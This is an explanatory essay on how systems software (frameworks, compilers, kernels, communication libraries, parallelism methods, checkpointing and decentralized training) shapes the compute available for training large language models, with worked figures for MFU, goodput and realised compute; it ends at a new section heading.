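# How systems software has shaped the pace of AI progress

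## What is systems software, and how does it enter AI progress?

Systems software is the code that runs an AI model on hardware. It includes the frameworks in which researchers describe a model, the compilers that translate that description, the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip, the libraries that carry data between chips, and the schedulers that keep thousands of chips working on one job. It does not include the model's design, training method or training data. Two developers with the same chips, design and data can still finish training weeks apart because one has better systems software.

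These chips are accelerators, designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from NVIDIA. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

### Models, training and inference

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its prediction of each next token. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, the model generates answers or sequences of actions, known as rollouts, a test or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means using a model to generate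 output while its parameters stay fixed.

Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, gives a sense of the scale of training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are used for any one token, because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through some of its specialised blocks and skips the rest. Pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA chips. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks and produced over 100 million rollouts. For every chip that updated the model during reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran only inference, so the speed of training depends partly on the speed of inference.

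### One training step, from Python to the chip

Training repeats one operation many thousands of times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, describes the operation's three parts. The forward pass runs a batch of tokens through the model's layers to produce predictions. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates which way to move the parameter to reduce the error. The optimiser then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

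A researcher writes all this in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, usually in Python. The code describes operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers and applying a function to the result. It doesn't have to specify the backward pass, which the framework derives, or how a particular chip should carry out the multiplication. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google's internal TPU fleet, places the framework at the top of the software stack, just under the model, as the layer where practitioners interact with the system.

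The next layer down is the compiler. PyTorch traditionally executed each operation as the Python program reached it, which is convenient but leaves no opportunity to optimise across operations. PyTorch's compiler captures many operations before running them. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes how one component reads the Python bytecode and extracts the operations into a graph, a second optimises the graph and rewrites it as low-level code for the target chip, and a final toolchain turns that code into machine instructions. The second component can generate new GPU code through Triton, a language and compiler from OpenAI, or call existing routines from libraries such as cuBLAS and CUTLASS. *PyGraph* (2025) notes that the finished module may mix the two.

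The chip runs a sequence of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation or several fused together. Fusing operations avoids sending intermediate results out to the chip's memory and back. The compiler generates some kernels, and specialists write others by hand. For Beam, Reflection AI used the compiler to fuse many of the minor operations and used an open-source kernel, FlashAttention-4, for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others.

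One chip can process only a small share of a large batch, so each chip ends the backward pass with gradients that reflect only its own tokens. A communication library combines them. On NVIDIA hardware this is usually NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library. Its best-known operation, AllReduce, aggregates values across GPUs and returns the result to every one of them (*NCCLZ*, 2026). If four chips compute gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the same parameter, AllReduce gives each chip the total, 12, so all four can make the same update. NCCL builds such operations from simple sends and receives, arranged in rings or trees. It uses direct links between GPUs inside a server and the network between servers. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that although the library is open source, few people understand its internal workings well, which makes bottlenecks hard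 to find.

Two further layers surround the step. The runtime loads data, starts the program and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training state that a run can restart from. The scheduler assigns chips to jobs. A training job needs all its chips at once and close together on the network, so the scheduler cannot assign it just any free chips.

The layers also interfere with one another. In Beam's pretraining, a kernel for a routine normalisation step took up so many of each chip's processing units that too few were left for the NCCL kernels that were supposed to run at the same time, and chips had to wait for data. Reflection's engineers swapped in a different kernel for the same mathematical operation, which made each training step 10% shorter without changing the model's design.

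### Measuring what the chips deliver

The standard unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each chip. For the H100, a GPU on sale since 2022, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes the chip can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. Ordinary training uses dense tables of numbers without that pattern, so the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

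No real run reaches its chips' peak FLOP per second. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of that peak that goes into arithmetic the model requires. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the chips' combined peak. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. Attention adds a further term that grows with the length of the text, but it was only about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining.

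MFU counts only the arithmetic the model requires, which excludes some of the work that keeps a chip busy. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. A measure of everything the hardware executes would count this repeated work. MFU leaves it out because, according to the *Playbook*, a chip with enough memory to avoid recomputation does fewer operations and finishes sooner, and a sensible measure should reward that. The "GPU utilisation" figure on ordinary monitoring screens is even less informative. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that this figure can stay high while MFU falls, since a chip waiting on its memory still registers as busy.

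MFU describes a run while it is running. Large runs also stop, because chips fail, networks fail and software crashes, and each time the run falls back to its last checkpoint and loses whatever it did since. Goodput measures that loss. It is the share of elapsed time that goes into training progress the run keeps. Beam's pretraining had a goodput of 77.0%, with 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and in the typical case training resumed 9.7 minutes after a failure. For the last fifth of the steps the team relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes and goodput rose to 92.3%. (Usage of the word varies. MaxText's *ML Goodput measurement* has the same ratio of productive to total time. Wongpanich and colleagues use "goodput" more broadly, for a product of three factors, one of which measures how close a program comes to the chip's peak and so does much the same job as MFU.)

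Multiplying these quantities gives realised compute, the number of FLOP that a run performs towards its final model:

realised compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × goodput × duration

A hypothetical run uses 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% MFU and 90% goodput. The GPUs have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. MFU and goodput together leave 36% of that, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the run performs about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table lists Beam's figures alongside those for this run.

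| | Illustrative H100 run | Beam pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 6,144 |
| Peak per chip, dense BF16 | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 2,250 trillion FLOP/s |
| MFU | 40% | 18% |
| Goodput | 90% | 77% |
| Duration | 90 days | 21.9 days |
| Realised compute | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Beam's compute can also be calculated from the model's side as a check. Multiplying 6 FLOP by 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two results differ by about 8%, which is close for such rounded inputs, but they would agree less well with the wrong MFU. Beam ran at 21% MFU in its steady state, but after each restart it took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of full speed. Reflection counts that slow period against MFU, not goodput, so the average MFU over all steps was 18%, which is the right figure to use with a goodput of 77%.

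### From realised to effective compute

The same number of FLOP buys more capability today than it did a few years ago, because developers have found better algorithms and better data. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines the compute-efficiency gain as the factor by which such an improvement cuts the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Effective compute is then:

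effective compute = realised compute × compute-efficiency gain

If the illustrative run uses methods three times as efficient as some reference method, its effective compute is about 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer using the reference method would need that many real operations to get an equally capable model. The threefold gain is an assumption, and estimates of how fast the real factor grows vary enormously. The definition also has a weakness, acknowledged in the essay. Training a small model on a large model's output greatly reduces the compute the small model needs, but it does not let a developer surpass the large model with the same budget.

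The term "software progress" can be confusing because it doesn't always include systems software. Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* covers algorithms, data quality and training techniques. A kernel that doubles training speed falls outside that definition because the model still needs the same number of FLOP. Such a kernel raises MFU, whereas a better learning algorithm raises the compute-efficiency gain. A developer who achieves both can multiply the benefits.

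### Three routes to faster progress

Systems software can affect AI progress by getting more compute out of the same chips, making it possible to train models that otherwise couldn't be trained, and speeding up experiments.

The extra compute is the easiest to quantify. In the illustrative run, raising MFU from 40% to 44% has the same effect as buying another 1,000 chips. But with 36% of the peak already going into useful work, flawless software would multiply the run's compute by at most 2.8. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues more generally in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so optimisation for a given setup cannot compound year after year the way growth in chips can. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has never trained a language model, but this part of his argument relies on arithmetic, not experience.

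But he also points out that keeping utilisation level takes continual work, since each generation of chips is faster and each cluster larger. If a company's MFU stays at 40% while its cluster grows tenfold, an outsider sees no progress in systems software. Yet the old code might have managed far less than 40% on the new cluster, or might not have run. The 2.8-fold ceiling on further gains over the present code does not limit how much the developer would have lost by leaving its old code unchanged, and that loss is probably more relevant for explaining the past.

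Some models cannot be trained without the right software because they don't fit in one chip's memory. According to the *Playbook*, a common training setup needs 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. A model with 405 billion needs 6,480 gigabytes, the memory of 81 H100s, before it processes any tokens. Without software that can split the model across chips, there is no training run and so no MFU to measure. Software also has a milder influence on model design. Early versions of Beam used attention components of width 256, but while moving to a new generation of chips, Reflection found that FlashAttention-4 had a correctness fault at that width. A width of 128 had broader kernel support and did not reduce quality in the company's tests, so the final model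 uses 128.

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, many of which need a lot of compute. The Epoch AI essay cites a researcher who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so small tests are not enough. Faster code lets a team run more trials on the same chips or get each answer sooner. Any benefit from this appears in the compute-efficiency gain of a later training run rather than in the realised compute of the current one, so the two factors in effective compute are not fully independent. The strength of this link is much less certain than the arithmetic of MFU.

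### Where systems software ends and algorithms begin

The division between the two factors is useful, but it is a convention, because it depends on which peak speed is used as the reference. The H100 can do arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format, at twice the peak speed of the 16-bit BF16. If the illustrative run moved most of its arithmetic to FP8 and each step became 1.5 times as fast, each chip would deliver 593 trillion useful FLOP/s instead of 396 trillion. Measured against the BF16 peak, MFU would rise from 40% to 60%, but the same run would have an MFU of only 30% measured against the FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion.

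Credit for FP8 is also hard to assign, because NVIDIA's designers put FP8 circuits in the chip, kernel programmers wrote code to use them, and researchers adapted the training method so that the coarser numbers did not spoil the model. If the coarser numbers still do some harm, and the model needs 5% more tokens to reach the same quality, that harm appears as a slight fall in compute efficiency. Byrnes groups number formats with the optimisations that a FLOP count misses, but he would classify the gain as hardware when it comes with a new chip that supports a narrower format.

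As a workable rule, a change is algorithmic if it alters the amount of arithmetic that a given capability requires, and systems software if it only makes the arithmetic faster. Under this rule, FP8 is mostly systems software. Mixture-of-experts designs are algorithmic, and both Byrnes and the Epoch AI essay classify them that way. But a mixture-of-experts model saves time only if the software can send each token to the chips that hold the right blocks, and collect the results, quickly enough to keep those chips from idling.

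Which rule an analyst chooses matters less than applying it consistently. Byrnes gives the example of a developer that trains at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, and sees utilisation drop to 40% because the larger network is harder to manage. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. This makes the new cluster 1.5 times as productive as it was at 40%, and the engineers may fairly call that an advance. But an analyst who estimates the developer's compute from its chip purchases at a constant 60% utilisation has already included that gain, and would count it twice by adding a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement.

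## How did software make it possible to train one model on thousands of chips?

Training a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), takes about 2.8 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) derives the 16 bytes for Adam, a widely used optimiser. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, because most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. The optimiser uses the other 12 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running statistics about its gradients, at 4 bytes each.

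Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass leaves for the backward pass. For GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, activations took about 60 gigabytes with a batch of 32 texts, and everything else took 24. Recomputing most of the activations during the backward pass, instead of storing them, cut the 60 gigabytes to 8 but required a third more arithmetic.

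A single chip is too slow to train a model of this size, as well as having too little memory. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 on one V100, NVIDIA's leading GPU when GPT-2 appeared, would take about 288 years. So the software has to divide both the memory and the work among many chips, without leaving them waiting for each other most of the time.

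### From hand-written GPU code to shared frameworks

Alex Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code for AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The network's 60 million parameters and their activations did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one of his GPUs, so he put half of the network on each of two GPUs and let them exchange results only at certain layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3, cites this as an early example of tensor parallelism.

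In 2012, Google's DistBelief trained models on ordinary processors, using tens of thousands of cores in all. It could split one model across machines and also run many copies of the model on different data. Each copy sent its gradients to central parameter servers and fetched new parameters without waiting for the other copies. This kept the machines busy, but a copy often computed its gradients from parameters that were out of date.

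General frameworks followed, starting with Google's TensorFlow in 2015, then Facebook's PyTorch soon afterwards and Google's JAX in 2018. They came with tested GPU routines, so researchers no longer had to write their own as Krizhevsky had, but they did little about memory limits. As late as 2019, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues, PyTorch's standard tool for training on many GPUs ran out of memory on 32-gigabyte GPUs when a model had more than 1.4 billion parameters.

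### Data parallelism

That tool used data parallelism, the simplest way to share the work. Every chip holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch and combines its gradients with the others' through an AllReduce.

A common way to carry out an AllReduce is to arrange the n chips in a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into n pieces. In the first n − 1 rounds, each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on in the next round. Every chip then holds one piece of the finished total. Another n − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring. Each round moves 1/n of the data, so the cost is:

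data sent per chip = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of the gradients

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients has 14 gigabytes of gradients. Each chip sends 24.5 gigabytes in a ring of 8 chips and just under 28 in a ring of 1,024. Data parallelism scales well because the volume per chip hardly grows. However, the number of rounds grows from 14 to 2,046, which increases the total delay.

Memory limits data parallelism, since every chip needs room for the whole model. Batch size limits it too, because each chip needs at least one text to work on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with batches of 1,536 texts, so data parallelism alone could have used at most 1,536 GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the actual run used roughly 10,000. A developer can enlarge the batch, but beyond some size the model learns less from each additional text, so adding chips speeds up training very little.

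### Pipeline parallelism

GPipe, which Google researchers published in 2018, splits the model by layers. With a 96-layer model on 8 chips, the first chip holds layers 1 to 12, the second holds 13 to 24, and so on. Each chip sends its activations to the next one and, on the backward pass, receives gradients from it.

If the whole batch went through at once, only one chip would be working at any moment. GPipe therefore cuts the batch into micro-batches, so that the second chip can work on one while the first chip starts another. Some idle time remains. With p stages and m micro-batches, the last stage has to wait p − 1 turns for its first micro-batch and then has m turns of work. The backward pass has the same gap in the other direction. This gives:

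idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 8 stages, 8 micro-batches leave the chips idle 47% of the time, and 32 micro-batches leave them idle 18% of the time. (Narayanan and colleagues use (p − 1)/m, which compares idle time with working time instead of with total time.)

Giving each pipeline more micro-batches requires a larger batch or fewer copies of the pipeline, so when the batch size is fixed, more data parallelism makes pipeline parallelism less efficient. If GPT-3's batch of 1,536 texts is split among 48 eight-stage pipelines, each pipeline gets 32 micro-batches of one text. If it is split among 192 pipelines, each gets only 8. The second arrangement uses four times as many chips but, by the formula, is only 2.6 times as fast.

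Better schedules can reduce memory use or idle time. GPipe runs every forward pass before the first backward pass, so a chip must store activations for every micro-batch. A later schedule alternates forward and backward passes, so a chip stores activations for at most as many micro-batches as there are stages, though the idle time is unchanged. To reduce idle time, Narayanan and colleagues gave each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. With four groups per chip, the idle share for 8 stages and 8 micro-batches falls from 47% to 18%, but the chips must send four times as much data between stages.

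### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the individual multiplications within a layer. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this in PyTorch by adding a few communication operations to an existing model. GPipe and Google's Mesh-TensorFlow required researchers to rewrite the model and relied on special compilers.

Shoeybi and colleagues' method is easiest to see in the feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a curved function called GeLU to every value, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. They split A by columns, so each of two chips computes half of the values completely and can apply GeLU without exchanging data. Each chip then multiplies its half by the matching rows of B, and a single AllReduce adds the two partial results. If A were split by rows, each chip would hold only part of every sum. The chips would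 have to add the parts together before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a sum differs from the sum of the GeLUs.

The attention block divides similarly because its attention heads are independent. A full layer needs two AllReduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Combining this method with data parallelism, the NVIDIA team trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, each running at 76% of the speed of a single GPU working alone.

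Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange a lot of data. For a model of GPT-3's shape, split eight ways, each chip sends about 350 megabytes per layer for every 2,048-token text, or 4.2 gigabytes for 12 layers. A pipeline boundary after those 12 layers carries only 50 megabytes in each direction. Tensor parallelism therefore works well only over the fast links inside a server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to spread a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

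### Sharding the optimiser's records

*ZeRO* came out a month after *Megatron-LM* and reduced the memory wasted in data parallelism. If 64 chips each hold a full copy of the model, they also hold 64 identical copies of the optimiser's records. ZeRO, which Microsoft released in its DeepSpeed library, gives each chip a different share, or shard, of this data, and each chip fetches the rest when needed.

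Rajbhandari and colleagues define three stages of sharding. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, ordinary data parallelism takes 120 gigabytes of memory per chip. Sharding the optimiser's records reduces that to 31.4 gigabytes, sharding the gradients as well reduces it to 16.6, and sharding the parameters too reduces it to 1.9.

The first two stages save memory without adding communication. Halfway through a ring AllReduce, each chip already holds one finished piece of the total gradient. The chip can use that piece to update its own share of the parameters, and the second half of the ring then distributes the updated parameters instead of gradients. Sharding the parameters raises the communication volume by 50%, because the chips must collect them for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. For Llama 3, Meta kept the collected parameters in memory between the two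 passes, which used more memory but avoided the second collection.

In principle, the third stage removes the memory limit, since a trillion parameters spread over 1,024 GPUs take only 16 gigabytes on each. The batch-size limit remains. Narayanan and colleagues tested ZeRO's third stage by itself on a GPT-3-sized model with a fixed batch of 1,536 texts. At the speeds they measured, training would take 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs, because the time spent on communication cancelled the gain from the added chips. With their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, the same increase in GPUs cut training time from 43 days to 23. The comparison somewhat favours their method because developers can also combine ZeRO with tensor parallelism, as they note, but it shows why large runs use several methods together.

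### Long texts and experts

Context parallelism, a later method for models trained on long texts, splits each text across chips. Each token in a language model attends to all the earlier ones, so the chip holding the end of a text would have far more work than the one holding the beginning. Meta trained Llama 3 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and balanced the load by cutting each text into twice as many chunks as there were chips. One chip took the first and last chunks, another took the second and second-to-last, and so on. The chips had to share the keys and values, which are the data about each token that attention looks up. The amount of this data grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the length, so communication takes relatively little time for long texts.

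Expert parallelism divides a mixture-of-experts model by placing some of its specialised blocks, or experts, on each chip. A small router picks the experts for each token, and the chips send the tokens to those experts and get the results back. In this pattern, known as all-to-all, each chip sends up to T × K × h values in each direction, for T tokens, K experts per token and h values per token. This volume doesn't depend on the total number of experts, which makes very large numbers of experts practical.

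Each token needs little arithmetic, though, so the chips have little computing to do while data moves between them. In a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token, the exchange can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimise it, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The load is also uneven, since a popular expert can receive more tokens than its chip can handle.

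Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, ran into both problems with a model of 535 billion parameters. The team had to write its own expert parallelism because JAX had no mature version for GPUs, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. At first the team trained on texts of only 4,000 tokens, partly to keep the load even. Tokens that exceeded an expert's capacity skipped that expert, which happened to about 3% of tokens. According to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), the team later switched to a different all-to-all method in the middle of the run, which finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens.

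### Fitting the methods to the network

In a large run, each chip has a place in several of these divisions at once. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers, so engineers use the fastest links for the methods that require the most communication.

| Method | What it divides | What chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Multiplications within a layer | Partial results | Four times per layer for each micro-batch |
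| Expert | Experts | Tokens and results | To the experts and back in each expert layer |
| Context | The text | Keys and values | In each attention layer |
| Pipeline | Groups of layers | Activations and their gradients | At each stage boundary for each micro-batch |
| Data | The batch | Gradients | Once per batch |
| Data with sharding | The batch and the training state | Gradients and parameters | Once or a few times per batch |

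Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 GPUs by combining 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server, 64 pipeline stages and 6 copies of the whole pipeline. They measured 52% of peak speed and estimated that a full training run would take 84 days. The 52% figure counts the recomputed forward pass, which model FLOPs utilization (MFU) leaves out, so the MFU was about 39%. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. It gave tensor parallelism the fastest links, followed by context, pipeline and data parallelism, and reached an MFU of 38% to 43%.

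The way a model is divided among chips also affects its design. The first and last stages of Llama 3's pipeline had extra work, such as turning tokens into numbers and computing the final predictions, so Meta removed one layer from each to even out the load. In mixture-of-experts models, attention layers and expert layers suit different divisions, but older frameworks made them share one. This could force a developer to use 64 GPUs for a set-up that needs only 8 with NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which lets each kind of layer have its own division.

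### Recovering from failures

All the methods described so far depend on every chip working. If one fails during an ordinary synchronised run, the others cannot complete the step, and the whole run has to restart from its last checkpoint.

The Llama 3 paper records such failures in unusual detail. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected.

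| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server components | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 | 2% |

The shares here come from the paper's counts because one of its printed percentages is wrong. It lists 148 failures from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The same error lowers the paper's figure for all GPU problems to 58.7%. Despite the failures, more than 90% of the elapsed time was spent on useful training. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and automatic recovery handled the rest of the failures.

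Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a failure. If each save pauses training for s seconds and failures come every F seconds on average, saving every T seconds wastes about s/T + T/(2F) of the run's time. The waste is smallest when T = √(2sF). With a failure every three hours and a 13-second pause per save, the best interval is about 9 minutes, and the run loses roughly 5% of its time, not counting restarts. If the pause is 0.02 seconds, the best interval is 21 seconds and the loss is 0.2%.

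*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both pauses as measured in tests on 16,384 GPUs. The longer one is for an older method that stops training while it writes the checkpoint. ByteDance's system copies the training state while training continues, both to ordinary server memory and to other machines that are unlikely to fail together with the original.

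The system also keeps a few spare machines ready, about 4 for a 1,024-machine job. When a job hangs, the system may remove a whole group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, because thousands of GPUs would sit idle while it searched for the exact cause. On average, the job resumed 93 seconds after the system located the most common type of GPU error. Invalid numbers in the calculation were much harder to trace and took 71 minutes. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, useful training made up to 97% of elapsed time, although the share slipped later when the team introduced new code for long texts.

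Goodput this high still takes work. Reflection AI's Beam run, on fewer chips and a year later, reached only 77% overall. High goodput is harder to maintain in larger jobs, because more chips mean more frequent failures and restarts take longer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had a goodput of 95% to 97%. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of 10 minutes, which would leave a goodput of only 44%. Setting up the communication library's connections alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

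Their solution keeps most of the cluster training when a GPU fails. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. Only the group with the failed GPU restarts, while the other 11 go on training with a slightly smaller batch. The returning group copies the current parameters from its neighbours and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. In a test with one deliberate failure, the whole cluster stopped for about 3 minutes instead of 10. The team calculates a goodput of 80% from this result.

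That figure is a projection from one short test, and it depends heavily on the failure rate. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and even the old method would achieve 80%. The new method would still be better, but the cluster would be workable without it.

### Training across distant sites

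Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, exchanges data only once every H steps. Between exchanges, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data. The sites then calculate how much their parameters have changed since the last exchange and average the changes. A second optimiser uses this average in place of a gradient to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the updated version. If H is 100, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary data parallelism.

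Unlike the methods above, DiLoCo changes the mathematics of training, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. It is therefore partly a learning algorithm, and any loss of quality lowers its compute efficiency. The original version also made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a successor in which a central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data.

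*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the new version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations, the required bandwidth with eight data centres fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, and goodput was 88% with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. The announcement compares this goodput with 27% for conventional training, but that baseline halts the whole run at every failure. The research paper also lists a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips, and its goodput was 58%.

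Developers can compress the exchanges further. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes methods that round each update to a few bits or send only its largest values, then add what was left out to a later update. Covenant AI combined such compression with DiLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. About 20 participants each contributed eight B200 GPUs. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of an AI research newsletter, judges the result comparable to a standard model from 2023 or 2024. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the compute used to pretrain Beam.

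Among published runs, Covenant-72B is the largest model trained this way on a substantial amount of data. Two demonstrations had more parameters. 0G, a decentralised AI infrastructure company, cites 107 billion for DiLoCoX in 2025, but describes it as a training framework, not a finished model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run with 100 billion parameters on 48 GPUs in five American data centres. Its developer stopped it after about two days to save money, when it had processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total.

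DiLoCo requires every site to have enough memory for the entire model, which is easy for a data centre but hard for a volunteer. Orion avoids this by splitting the model into a 16-stage pipeline that runs over the internet, with one GPU per stage. Activations have to travel between sites constantly, so Orion compresses them 64-fold, from 141 megabytes to 2.2 per transfer. The GPUs reached about 65% of the speed they would have had in a single data centre. It is still unknown whether a model trained with such heavy compression ends up as good as an ordinary one, because the run was far too short to tell.

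### Models that depended on these methods

At 16 bytes per parameter, a chip with 80 gigabytes can train at most 5 billion parameters with plain data parallelism, and fewer in practice because activations also use memory. GPT-3, the largest Llama 3 model, Beam and Marin are all far larger than that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model with 2 trillion parameters, as the largest model with known training details. Behemoth needs 32 terabytes, the memory of 400 such chips.

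A developer could in theory keep the model in ordinary server memory and move pieces to the GPU as needed. Training GPT-3 this way would have required 2.8 terabytes of server memory for each of up to 1,536 GPUs. If those GPUs were V100s, training would have taken 68 days even at full speed, and the constant transfers would have added much more time. Sharing one copy among the GPUs would avoid most of that memory use, but that is ZeRO's method.

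Mixture-of-experts models depend even more on these methods, because such models reduce arithmetic but not memory. DeepSeek-V3 does the arithmetic of a 37-billion-parameter model but would need 11 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Developers could not have used mixture-of-experts models at anything like their present scale without software to spread the experts over many chips. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines. People had previously considered this unfeasible because of limits in the machines' design and networks.

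Recovery software was just as necessary. Without checkpoints, a synchronised run that fails every three hours will practically never complete 54 days of training, however well its engineers have divided the model among the chips.

However, no single method for dividing the model was indispensable. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that ZeRO alone could have trained a GPT-3-sized model in 74 days, which is slow but feasible. GPipe, Mesh-TensorFlow, Megatron-LM and ZeRO appeared within about a year of one another, from teams at Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. If one of those teams had not developed its method, the others would probably have developed a substitute within a year or two. If nobody had found a way to divide models across chips, developers would have had to use their extra chips to train models of a few billion parameters on more data.

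## How do compilers, kernels and number formats speed up a single chip?

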